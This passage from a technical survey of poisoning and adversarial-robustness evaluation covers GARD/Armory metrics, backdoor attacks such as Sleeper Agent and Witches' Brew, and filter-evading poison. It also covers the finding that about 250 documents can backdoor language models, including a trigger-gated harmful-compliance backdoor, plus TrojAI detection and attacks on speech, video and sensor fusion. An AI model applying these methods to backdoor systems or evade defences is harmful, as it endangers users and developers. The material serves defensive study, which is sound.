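3. Apply the defence. If it is a filter, this often means training a first model on the poisoned data, looking for examples that the model represents oddly, and deleting them.
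4. Train the final model on the remaining data.
5. Test the final model on clean images and on the attacker's images.
6. Repeat everything with new random choices, because the initial parameters and the selection of images can decide whether the attack works.

GARD's two main scores require models trained on clean data ($N$) and on poisoned data with no defence ($P$), the new defence ($M$) and the baseline defence ($B$). With four amounts of poison and ten repeats, this means training 10 models on clean data and 120 on poisoned data. Training ten more on clean data with the new defence would show how much the defence reduces performance when there is no poisoning. These 140 runs cover one attack on one network design.

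Researchers have often run few trials of each attack. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) re-tested several published attacks on image classifiers and found that the original experiments had used as few as 10, 30 or 50 trials. If an attack succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 trials and about 10 with 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 100 trials as a compromise between thoroughness and the amount of computation required.

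### What each attack optimises

Armory's *Poisoning*, last updated in October 2022, describes four main attacks on classifiers.

| Attack | Labels of the poisoned examples | Trigger in the training data | What the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | Wrong | Visible | Source-class images with the trigger |
| Clean-label backdoor | Right | Visible | Source-class images with the trigger |
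| Witches' Brew | Right | None | Particular unaltered images |
| Sleeper Agent | Right | Hidden | Source-class images with the trigger |

The dirty-label backdoor, which Gu and colleagues used on stop signs, involves no optimisation at all.

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. This alone may achieve little, because the model can learn to recognise a speed-limit sign by its ordinary appearance and ignore the trigger. The attacker therefore spoils the ordinary appearance first:

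$$\hat{x} = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

This is the same problem that PGD solves, applied to a training image. The small change $\delta$ makes the image hard for a model to recognise, so the trigger that the attacker adds afterwards is the easiest clue for the new model to learn.

Witches' Brew uses gradient matching. The attacker wants one particular image $x_t$ to receive the label $y_{\text{adv}}$, but cannot put $x_t$ into the training set with that label. Instead, the attacker makes small changes $\delta_i$ to other images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction:

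$$\min_{\delta}\ 1-\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}),\ \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\right)$$

The expression is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Each poisoned image keeps its correct label $y_i$, and nobody has to alter $x_t$ when the system is in use.

Sleeper Agent also aligns gradients, but it targets source-class images that contain a trigger rather than one chosen image. The poisoned training images do not show the trigger, so a person searching the dataset for a repeated patch would not find one. The attacker computes the changes to these images on a substitute model and does not need to know the victim's network design.

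### How filters look for poison

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two standard filters, examine the network's internal representation of each example. The representation is a list of numbers, called activations, usually taken from one of the last layers. In a dirty-label attack, the network gives real speed-limit signs and relabelled stop signs the same label for different reasons, so their activations tend to differ.

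Activation clustering takes all the examples with one label, compresses their activations to a few dimensions, and divides them into two groups. If one group is unusually small or clearly separate from the other, the filter treats it as poison. However, the algorithm splits even a clean class in two, so a class with two natural kinds of image can look poisoned.

Spectral signatures look for the direction $v$ in which the activations of one class vary most. If $r_i$ is the activation list of example $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the class average, the example's score is

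$$s_i = \left((r_i-\bar{r})\cdot v\right)^2.$$

A large group of poisoned examples pulls $v$ towards itself, so those examples receive high scores. The filter deletes the highest-scoring examples, and the defender has to guess how many to delete.

Armory compares such filters with two artificial ones. A perfect filter deletes exactly the poisoned examples, which the tester already knows, and shows roughly the best result that filtering could achieve. A random filter deletes examples regardless of whether they are poisoned. If a real filter removes a fifth of the data and the attack weakens, the random filter shows how much of the improvement comes from having fewer examples, including fewer poisoned ones.

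### A filter that removes the poison and harms the model

Armory reports four main metrics for the final model:

- accuracy on clean test images from all classes;
- accuracy on clean test images from the source class;
- accuracy on all classes when the source-class images carry the trigger;
- the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered source-class images that receive the target label.

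A successful attack leaves all four high, so a good defence should lower only the last. Armory also counts how many clean examples a filter deleted by mistake.

These metrics can miss serious damage to a small group of images. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 1,000 clean images each, and an attacker adds 50 images of stop signs relabelled as speed-limit signs. Of the clean speed-limit images, 900 were taken by day and 100 at night.

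| Images labelled "speed limit" | Number | Deleted by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, by day | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Real, at night | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Relabelled stop signs | 50 | 50 (100%) |

Suppose the filter has caught all the poison and the attack success rate falls from 90% to 2%. With only 20 night images left to learn from, the model's accuracy on speed-limit signs at night falls from 90% to 55%, while accuracy by day stays at 95%. Accuracy on the whole speed-limit class falls by 3.5 points, and accuracy over ten equally common classes falls by 0.35 points. Accuracy on the source class, stop signs, does not change, so all four metrics look excellent despite the drop in accuracy at night.

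GARD's poisoning group devised two bias metrics to reveal this kind of harm. Both use the statistical parity difference, which subtracts the rate of some event in one part of a class from its rate in the other part. For filter bias, the event is deletion:

$$\frac{18}{900}-\frac{80}{100} = -0.78$$

For model bias, the event is a correct answer, and the difference here is $0.95 - 0.55 = 0.40$. An unbiased filter or model scores close to zero.

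Armory uses activations from a separate, previously trained model to split each class into typical images and outliers. It has no record of which photographs were taken at night, for example, so the split may not match a group that matters to users. A score near zero therefore doesn't rule out harm to some other group.

Another metric, which Armory calls perplexity, compares the class distribution $p$ of the wrongly deleted images with the class distribution $q$ of the clean data. The documentation gives the formula $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$ and a range from 0 to 1, where 1 means no bias. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ is never negative, so the formula never gives less than 1. A minus sign in the exponent would fix this. In the example, all the wrongly deleted images come from a class that makes up a tenth of the clean data, so the corrected value is 0.1.

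### Two meanings of "fraction poisoned"

Armory's `fraction_poisoned` setting is a share of the source class in the dirty-label scenarios, but a share of the whole dataset in the Witches' Brew scenario. With 50,000 images in ten equal classes, a value of 0.1 means 500 poisoned images in a dirty-label test and 5,000 in a Witches' Brew test. Witches' Brew poisons only the target class, which has 5,000 images, so Armory caps higher settings at that number without warning. If a chart plotted both attacks against `fraction_poisoned`, each value up to 0.1 would represent ten times as many poisoned images for Witches' Brew as for the dirty-label attack.

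### How fragile the published attacks were

Even a correctly stated percentage of poisoned data can mislead. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, the attacks' success rates rose and fell with no consistent trend. Two attacks swapped rank, so the stronger attack at one dataset size can be the weaker one at another.

Other details of the experiments mattered more. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one element at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, try to make the model mislabel one chosen image. The other two, clean-label and hidden-trigger, plant backdoors. The table gives success rates in percent.

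| Attack | Original conditions | Standard training | ResNet-18 network | Pixel changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 7 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 12 | 88 | 80 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 80 | 10 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 18 | 59 |

"Standard training" means stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, with randomly cropped and flipped images. Most developers train image classifiers this way without thinking about security, yet it weakened every attack, and three of the four almost stopped working. (For convex polytope, the paper's text gives 19% instead of 12%.) The attacks on a chosen image also depended on the exact picture. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the tester flipped that picture horizontally, which suggests that an attack on a car or a person may fail when the target is seen from a new angle.

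Some attacks called "clean-label" did not meet that description. Feature collision, for example, made one picture of a cat unrecognisable, which a person checking labels would probably notice.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a common benchmark. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set. Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time, and the other five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2% of the time in this test but 44% on a different image collection. It also reached 85% on CIFAR-10 when the victim reused a network that the attacker knew and retrained only its last layer.

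These results should reduce confidence in defences as well as attacks, because any filter will appear to protect a model from an attack that fails 99% of the time against an ordinary training run. The tester first needs to show that the poison works on the undefended model. The benchmark limits the attacker to small pixel changes and correct labels, so it doesn't show that poisoning in general is weak. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change labels, which makes the task much easier.

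### Poison built to pass the filters

Attackers can also design poisoned data to evade the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied attacks that raise a classifier's overall error rate. Filters stopped every existing attack tested, but none of those attacks had been designed to evade them. The paper's new attacks, which took the filters into account, got past all five types.

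| What the filter deletes | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|
| Points far from the average of their class | The attacker keeps them within the allowed distance |
| Points far out along the line between the class averages | The attacker keeps them within the allowed distance |
| Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Many similar points lead the model to fit them |
| Points outside the data's main directions of variation | A tight cluster shifts those directions towards itself |
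| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The nearest neighbours are also poison |

Clustering the poison makes the attack harder to detect. It also reduces the computation needed, because the attacker only has to find a few locations. But the effect of each candidate location depends on the model that the defender would learn from it, so a direct search requires retraining the model repeatedly. One of the attacks avoids this by first finding "decoy" parameters, which fit the training data well but make many errors on the test data, and then finding points that would lead training to those parameters.

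With the defences in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, could make the model more vulnerable, because it became less able to fit the few poisoned points.

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure, although they report that the attacks remained strong without the test data. Their experiments used linear classifiers, which are far quicker to retrain than deep networks. The five filters they tested did not include activation clustering or spectral signatures, so the percentages don't directly measure how well those two defences work. But both share the weakness that the attacks exploited, because they also judge each point by comparison with data the attacker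 has partly poisoned.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models are trained on so much text that an attacker would have to write a lot to poison even a tiny percentage of it. For example, 0.1% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters would be about 260 million tokens (words and word fragments). If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more text.

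Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

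Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team used perplexity per token to measure how much less predictable a model's output became after the trigger. A rise of 50 indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

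Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The examples were less effective when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed.

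The evidence for a near-constant number of poisoned examples is good within this range, but applying it to much larger models is extrapolation. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not apply the safety training that developers normally add to the poisoned pretrained models, and they describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive such training as inconclusive.

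The result also may not hold for images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning*, attacks did not consistently grow stronger when the dataset grew and the poisoned share stayed at 1%, as they should have if only the number of poisoned examples mattered. A scenario should therefore state both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues did not test a defence. Repeating all 72 training runs with a single filter would have meant 72 more, and the filter would have had to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words. Vassilev and colleagues had already noted that filtering works worst when poisoned data is sparse.

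### TrojAI's hidden models

A customer who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. The TrojAI programme, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied whether an inspector could detect a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan, from the model alone. Work began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

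For each round, testers at NIST and other institutions produced clean and poisoned models and divided them into three sets. They published the first set for researchers to learn from. They kept the second hidden on their own computers, where researchers could submit a detector about every 12 hours. A team could use repeated submissions to tune its detector to the hidden set, so the testers used the third set to check for this. IARPA explains that they posted results on a public leaderboard and analysed the submissions after each round.

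The testers could train each model once and use it to test every detector, because a detector does not change how a model learns. Later rounds were harder because the testers published fewer examples, in some cases only one clean and one poisoned model.

The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability $p$ that a model is poisoned, its penalty is $-\ln p$ for a poisoned model and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a clean one. For a clean model, the penalty is 0.92 at $p=0.6$ and 4.6 at $p=0.99$, although both give the same wrong verdict. Teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

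IARPA therefore made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) the main score. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. AUC and cross-entropy can give very different results. In a round from August 2020, one detector had an AUC of 0.71, better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. AUC is fairer for comparing methods, but it doesn't provide the threshold that a customer needs to judge a single suspicious model.

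Two approaches dominated. Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's parameters and compares them with those of known clean and poisoned models. It is fast and had an AUC of 0.99 on small malware detectors in two rounds, but only 0.75 on object detectors. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model give one particular answer. Finding such a pattern suggests that somebody planted it. This approach takes more computing but generally coped better with large models. The table shows some of its results.

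| Task of the hidden models | Round | Highest AUC listed | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Judging sentiment in text | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | one team only |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | one team only |
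| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for language models are surprising, because the final report's summary calls them a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection obsolete. The round was easier than real life in several ways. The testers had fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones, which generally makes a backdoor easier to find. The winning detector looked for a fixed sentence that the model had learned to produce, and the poisoned models that the detector's developers describe had that kind of backdoor. The round also included a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

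The last condition was important. Reese and colleagues report a test on 12 language models with weaker backdoors, which the testers had trained but left out of the official round. Four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00 in that round varied widely on these models, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but enough to show that a perfect official score did not guarantee success outside the entry conditions. The problem is not universal, since weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question answering. Other researchers can investigate it with *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public collection of left-over TrojAI models, although some are of poor quality according to its description.

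Detectors also raised false alarms on some clean models that had picked up accidental shortcuts that behaved like backdoors. The false alarms were sometimes related to how much adversarial training a clean model had received, so this defence against altered inputs may make a model harder to inspect for poison. Detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate and length of training, which a customer would rarely know.

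Late in the programme, IARPA added rounds on removing backdoors. The score, Fidelity, multiplies the share of attack success that a method removes by the share of normal accuracy that it preserves:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. The first factor equals GARD's DFOM if the trigger would never work on a clean model. The second accounts for lost accuracy on clean inputs, which DFOM leaves out. If a method cuts attack success from 96% to 24% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its Fidelity is $0.75 \times 0.9$, or about 0.68. But the product doesn't show which factor was low. A method scores 0.5 if it halves attack success and preserves all the accuracy, or if it removes the backdoor completely and halves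 the accuracy.

On a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's example code had 0.45. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because a defender who has weakened one still cannot be certain that the model is clean.

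## Tests on audio, video and combined sensors

Most results so far concern still images, and a tester cannot rerun an image test unchanged on other inputs. Limits on pixel changes do not describe what a listener would hear, and rooms often add echoes before sound reaches a microphone. Video gives the attacker many frames to alter, and a tracker has to follow the same person from one frame to the next. When a system has several sensors, the attacker can attack one or all of them.

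### Measuring how loud an attack is

For sound, the attack budget is often a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original recording $x$ with the power of the attacker's change $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_t x_t^2}{\sum_t \delta_t^2}\ \text{decibels}$$

A higher SNR means a quieter attack. At 20 decibels (dB), the change has a hundredth of the recording's power and a tenth of its amplitude. At 40 dB, it has a ten-thousandth of the power and a hundredth of the amplitude.

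SNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. It is calculated over the whole clip, so a change under a loud vowel counts the same as an equally strong hiss during a pause, although the hiss is easier to hear. Armory's *Measurement Overview* also lists an SNR calculated from the spectrogram, which shows the sound's frequencies over time, but neither version models human hearing.

The test also needs a model of the room. In some of Armory's speech tests, the sound reaches the recogniser unchanged. Others add one "multipath" channel, which represents sound arriving by a second route. In its simplest form, this is an echo with strength $a$ that arrives $k$ samples late:

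$$x'_t = x_t + a\,x_{t-k}$$

All of these speech attacks are digital. They show what an attacker could do to a recording, but not whether the attack would work when played aloud in a real room, where echoes, loudspeakers and microphones distort the sound.

### Speech recognition with and without MP3

Armory's main speech results are for Deep Speech 2, an older speech recogniser, on LibriSpeech, a public collection of recordings of people reading books aloud. Results for a newer recogniser, HuBERT, are still marked "coming soon". With no attack, the defence, MP3 compression, raises the word error rate from 0.10 to 0.13, or from 0.11 to 0.15 in the runs with a target phrase.

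| Attack | SNR | Word error rate, no defence | Word error rate, MP3 | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 20 dB | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| Kenansville | 30 dB | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| Kenansville | 40 dB | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1,000 |
| PGD, any error | 20 dB | 0.46 | 0.53 | 100 |
| PGD, any error | 30 dB | 0.46 | 0.50 | 100 |
| PGD, any error | 40 dB | 0.33 | 0.36 | 100 |
| PGD, random target phrase | 20 dB | 1.03 | 1.01 | 100 |
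| PGD, random target phrase | 30 dB | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 |
| PGD, random target phrase | 40 dB | 0.88 | 0.84 | 100 |

MP3 compression makes the transcript worse in all six rows where the attacker only wants to cause an error. The Kenansville attack discards the faintest components of the sound, and MP3 also discards detail, which may be why the combination is worse than either alone. When the attacker wants the transcript to contain a particular phrase, compression lowers the error rate slightly, by at most 0.04, but the transcript is still almost entirely wrong.

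With an echo in the channel, untargeted PGD at 20 dB raised the undefended error rate to 0.96, compared with 0.46 without the echo. The echo alone accounts for little of this difference, since it raised the clean error rate only from 0.10 to 0.13. The two runs may have used different attack settings, so the figures don't prove that echoes help attackers, but they do show that a test without echoes can underestimate the damage. Armory has no MP3 results for the tests with an echo.

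The way a tester combines results from different clips also affects the score. Suppose that a recogniser gets both words of a two-word command wrong and one word of a 20-word sentence. Averaging the two error rates gives 0.53, but dividing the three errors by the 22 words gives 0.14. Armory's total word error rate uses the second method, which gives short commands very little weight. That is reasonable for dictation, but not for a device that obeys short commands.

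### Few wrong words, opposite meaning

Word error rate counts all words equally. If a recogniser transcribes "he is a good person" as "he is a bad person", one word in five is wrong and the rate is 0.20. The same change in a 20-word sentence gives a rate of 0.05, half of Deep Speech 2's ordinary error rate. An attack that reverses a sentence's meaning could therefore produce a lower error rate than normal transcription.

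Armory's contradiction test is designed to catch this. The attacker changes a few key words of the true sentence to make a target that contradicts it, then uses PGD to make the recogniser output that target. The metric classifies each transcript as agreeing with the true sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. The table gives the share of 100 clips whose transcripts contradicted the true sentence.

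| Condition | No defence | MP3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 7% |
| Attack at 20 dB | 98% | 96% |
| Attack at 30 dB | 95% | 79% |
| Attack at 40 dB | 53% | 34% |

The 5% with no attack may come from ordinary transcription mistakes or from the metric itself. At 20 dB the attack almost always succeeds, and compression makes no measurable difference. Compression provides some protection against the quieter attacks, probably because the attacker needs precise changes to produce a particular sentence and MP3 disturbs those changes. Compression recovers 18% of the loss at 30 dB and 40% at 40 dB, by DARPA's DFOM formula. A tester who looked only at the word error rates for untargeted attacks would have rejected MP3 as harmful at all three levels.

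Armory doesn't report the word error rate for these runs, so the low rates in the example were calculated, not measured. Its software scores every targeted attack against both the true sentence and the attacker's target sentence. The published table for random target phrases includes only the score against the true sentence, which cannot distinguish the attacker's target sentence from gibberish.

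### Attacks spread over time

An attacker can spread a change over a whole video or concentrate it in a few frames. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Training for Video Action Recognition* (2022) describes attacks that make the picture flicker and "frame saliency" attacks that alter only some frames. Checking frames one at a time could easily miss a flicker, because each frame might have only a faint tint. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) presents a flicker that does not have to be synchronised with the camera's frames and demonstrates it in a real scene.

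The attack budget therefore has to cover time as well. Suppose one attack changes the pixels in all 100 frames of a clip by up to 2 steps, and another changes only four frames, by up to 50 steps. The largest change in each frame averages 2 over the clip in both cases, but the maximum for any frame is 2 in the first and 50 in the second. Armory can report both the average and the maximum, and a scenario that limits only one of them permits very different attacks.

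### Tracking pedestrians

Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* tests a program that tracks one pedestrian through a simulated street. The adversarial patch keeps the same pattern throughout the video, while its position and apparent size change as the camera moves. The score is mean IoU, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes around the pedestrian divided by the total area the two boxes cover, averaged over all frames.

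On 20 test videos, the patch lowers mean IoU from 0.52 to 0.15. Video compression, used as a defence, raises the score under attack to 0.17 but lowers the clean score to 0.45. On the 20 development videos, compression raises the clean score from 0.55 to 0.57 and the attacked score from 0.14 to 0.19. Because compression lowers the clean score on one set and raises it on the other, the gains of 0.02 and 0.05 under attack are too small to count as evidence of protection.

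Following several pedestrians at once adds the problem of keeping their identities apart. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* reports three scores. Detection accuracy (DetA) measures how well the detections match the real pedestrians, and association accuracy (AssA) measures how consistently the tracker connects detections of the same person over time. HOTA combines them:

$$\mathrm{HOTA} \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{DetA}\times\mathrm{AssA}}$$

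The exact version averages this over several levels of strictness about the boxes' position. The table covers 20 development videos.

| Condition | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression, no attack | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| JPEG compression and Robust DPatch | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

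Compressing the frames as a defence does more harm than the Robust DPatch attack. The attack lowers HOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, by 0.07, while compression lowers it by 0.13 on clean video. With both, HOTA is 0.34, so the defence has a DFOM of −2. Armory's results do not include compression against the stronger Adversarial Patch.

Adversarial Patch reduces DetA by 63% but AssA by only 8%, so it works almost entirely by disrupting detection. AssA averages over matched detections, so a pedestrian who disappears completely hardly affects it. The square root in HOTA makes the damage look milder, with a fall of 42%. None of the three scores shows how long the tracker loses a person, which matters more for driving than the average over a video.

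### Whether a second sensor helps

Designers often hope that a second sensor will correct the first. Suppose a car has a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. An attack deceives the camera with probability $a$ and the LiDAR with probability $b$, independently of each other. If the car reacts to any object that either sensor reports, the chances of hiding a real object and of creating a false one are

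$$\Pr(\text{hide}) = ab, \qquad \Pr(\text{appear}) = 1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

With $a=b=0.3$, the chance of hiding an object falls to 9%, but the chance of creating a false one rises to 51%. Requiring both sensors to agree swaps the two formulas. A fixed rule for combining the sensors can therefore reduce one risk only by increasing the other. The calculation assumes that the sensors are deceived independently, which is false if one attack deceives both.

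Many systems combine sensors with a neural network instead of a fixed rule, and the network may depend heavily on each sensor. Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* tests a classifier that identifies climate zones from satellite radar and optical images. Accuracy falls from 58.3% to zero when the attacker patches either image and leaves the other untouched, even at a patch ratio of only 0.05. Random guessing among the 17 classes would score about 6%. Defending with JPEG compression makes no difference. The test used 1,000 images, so chance does not explain the result.

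The following mAP scores from Armory are for undefended detectors in the simulated street and overhead scenes. If a detector uses both colour and depth images, Adversarial Patch alters both.

| Images | Number | Colour only: clean, attacked | Colour and depth: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, test | 20 | 0.79, 0.38 | 0.90, 0.50 |
| Street, development | 31 | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.66 |
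| Overhead, development | 20 | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.66, 0.14 |
| Overhead, test | 15 | 0.60, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.19 |

Under attack, the detector with depth keeps 56% of its clean score on the street test images and the colour-only detector keeps 48%, although their scores drop by almost the same amount, 0.40 and 0.41. Adding depth made the detector more accurate on clean images, and it kept about the same lead under attack. It also reported fewer objects that weren't there, 22.55 per image compared with 42.55. That could be an advantage for a car that might brake for each of them, but 20 images are too few to say how large the advantage is.

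The overhead development images offer a fairer comparison, because the two detectors perform equally well before the attack. Under attack, the detector with depth scores 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the one without, so depth seems to help a little, but neither detector is usable. Fusion does better on the overhead test images, but the attacker in that run could shift depth readings by only 3 centimetres instead of 3 metres, so the depth data was almost unchanged.

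The detectors are also separate models and may differ in more than their use of depth. Attacking the combined detector through colour alone, depth alone and then both would show how much protection each sensor provides. Armory reports only the attack on both.

### One object against camera and LiDAR

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors by changing an object's shape, because a sticker that changes its colour hardly affects a LiDAR and a laser aimed at a LiDAR may not fool a camera. They took a digital model of an ordinary traffic cone, bench or toy car, simulated how each sensor would see it, and adjusted its surface until neither sensor's detector reported it. In the main test, no point on the surface moved more than 2 cm in any direction.

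The targets were detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use fixed rules to combine the sensors. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their answers could have recovered it. Across 100 real road scenes, the success rate was 100% for the cones and benches and 91% to 97% for the toy cars. Random dents of similar size succeeded only 8% of the time, so the result depends on the optimisation. Cao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the models, but objects made for one combination of detectors also worked on others about 75% of the time.

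The physical evidence is more limited. With a LiDAR on a real vehicle, Apollo's detector found an ordinary 75 cm cube in 84 of 99 frames and a printed adversarial cube in one of 108. That test had no camera because the team lost access to the vehicle. They tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where a small printed cone escaped detection at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none. These runs repeated one cone, one road and one speed, so they show that the failure is reliable in that situation but provide little evidence about others.

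Cao and colleagues also tried several defences. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, worked best. It reduced the attack's success on the cone from 100% to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect, which gives a DFOM of 0.34. Adding adversarial objects to the training data of one camera detector reduced the success rate of the bench attack to 69%. A form of adversarial training that uses little computation reduced it only to 95%, perhaps because the attack used during training took just two steps. None of these tests used an attack adapted to the defence.

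### Newer tests of combined sensors

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles. They found that most cover attacks on a single sensor type, few examine how the sensors are combined, and real-world testing is limited. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one exception, a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar at once.

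Attackers often don't need to target every sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports successful camera-only attacks on six models that use neural networks to combine camera and LiDAR data, the kind of fusion that Cao and colleagues did not test. In the worst case, mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.824 to 0.353, even though the LiDAR data were unaltered.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, compared the effects of altering the camera images with those of altering the radar data in five models. The distortions included blur and false or missing radar points. The table gives the relative loss of average precision for the two object detectors at the strongest setting of four attacks.

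| Attack | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% |
| Radar: 200% error in distance | 8% | 4% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 3% | 3% |
| Radar: 50% false points added | 7% | 2% |

Models that estimate distance were affected more. One model's average error grew fivefold under the same motion blur, but by only 13% when the radar distances were wrong by 200%.

Zhou and colleagues explain that these models rely mainly on the camera and filter out doubtful radar points. The small losses under radar attack may therefore mean that the models handle false radar data well, or that radar contributes so little that corrupting it hardly matters. In the second case, radar can't compensate when the camera fails. Blurred images and missing radar points also have no common scale, so the conclusion that the camera is the weaker sensor holds only for the chosen settings.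 Clean scores differ between the paper's camera and radar tests (0.473 and 0.575 for CRN), so relative losses are safer to compare than raw scores. Zhou and colleagues tested no defence and did not optimise their distortions against the models.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark for LiDAR, with more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives. It simulates lasers that add a false vehicle or erase a real one. Of the nine detectors tested, only LoGoNet also uses a camera. Erasing points in a 20-degree sector around the target made LoGoNet miss it in essentially every case, but its score across all objects fell only from 68.6 to 64.9. This score hides the attack because one missing vehicle counts for little among many, much as word error rate hides a change that reverses a sentence's meaning.

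The camera still had a view of the erased vehicle. However, Zhang and colleagues counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70%, and distance estimates from a camera can easily be off by more than that allows. LoGoNet may have detected some of the vehicles but placed them too inaccurately to count, and even those detections would be useful to a car that needs to brake.

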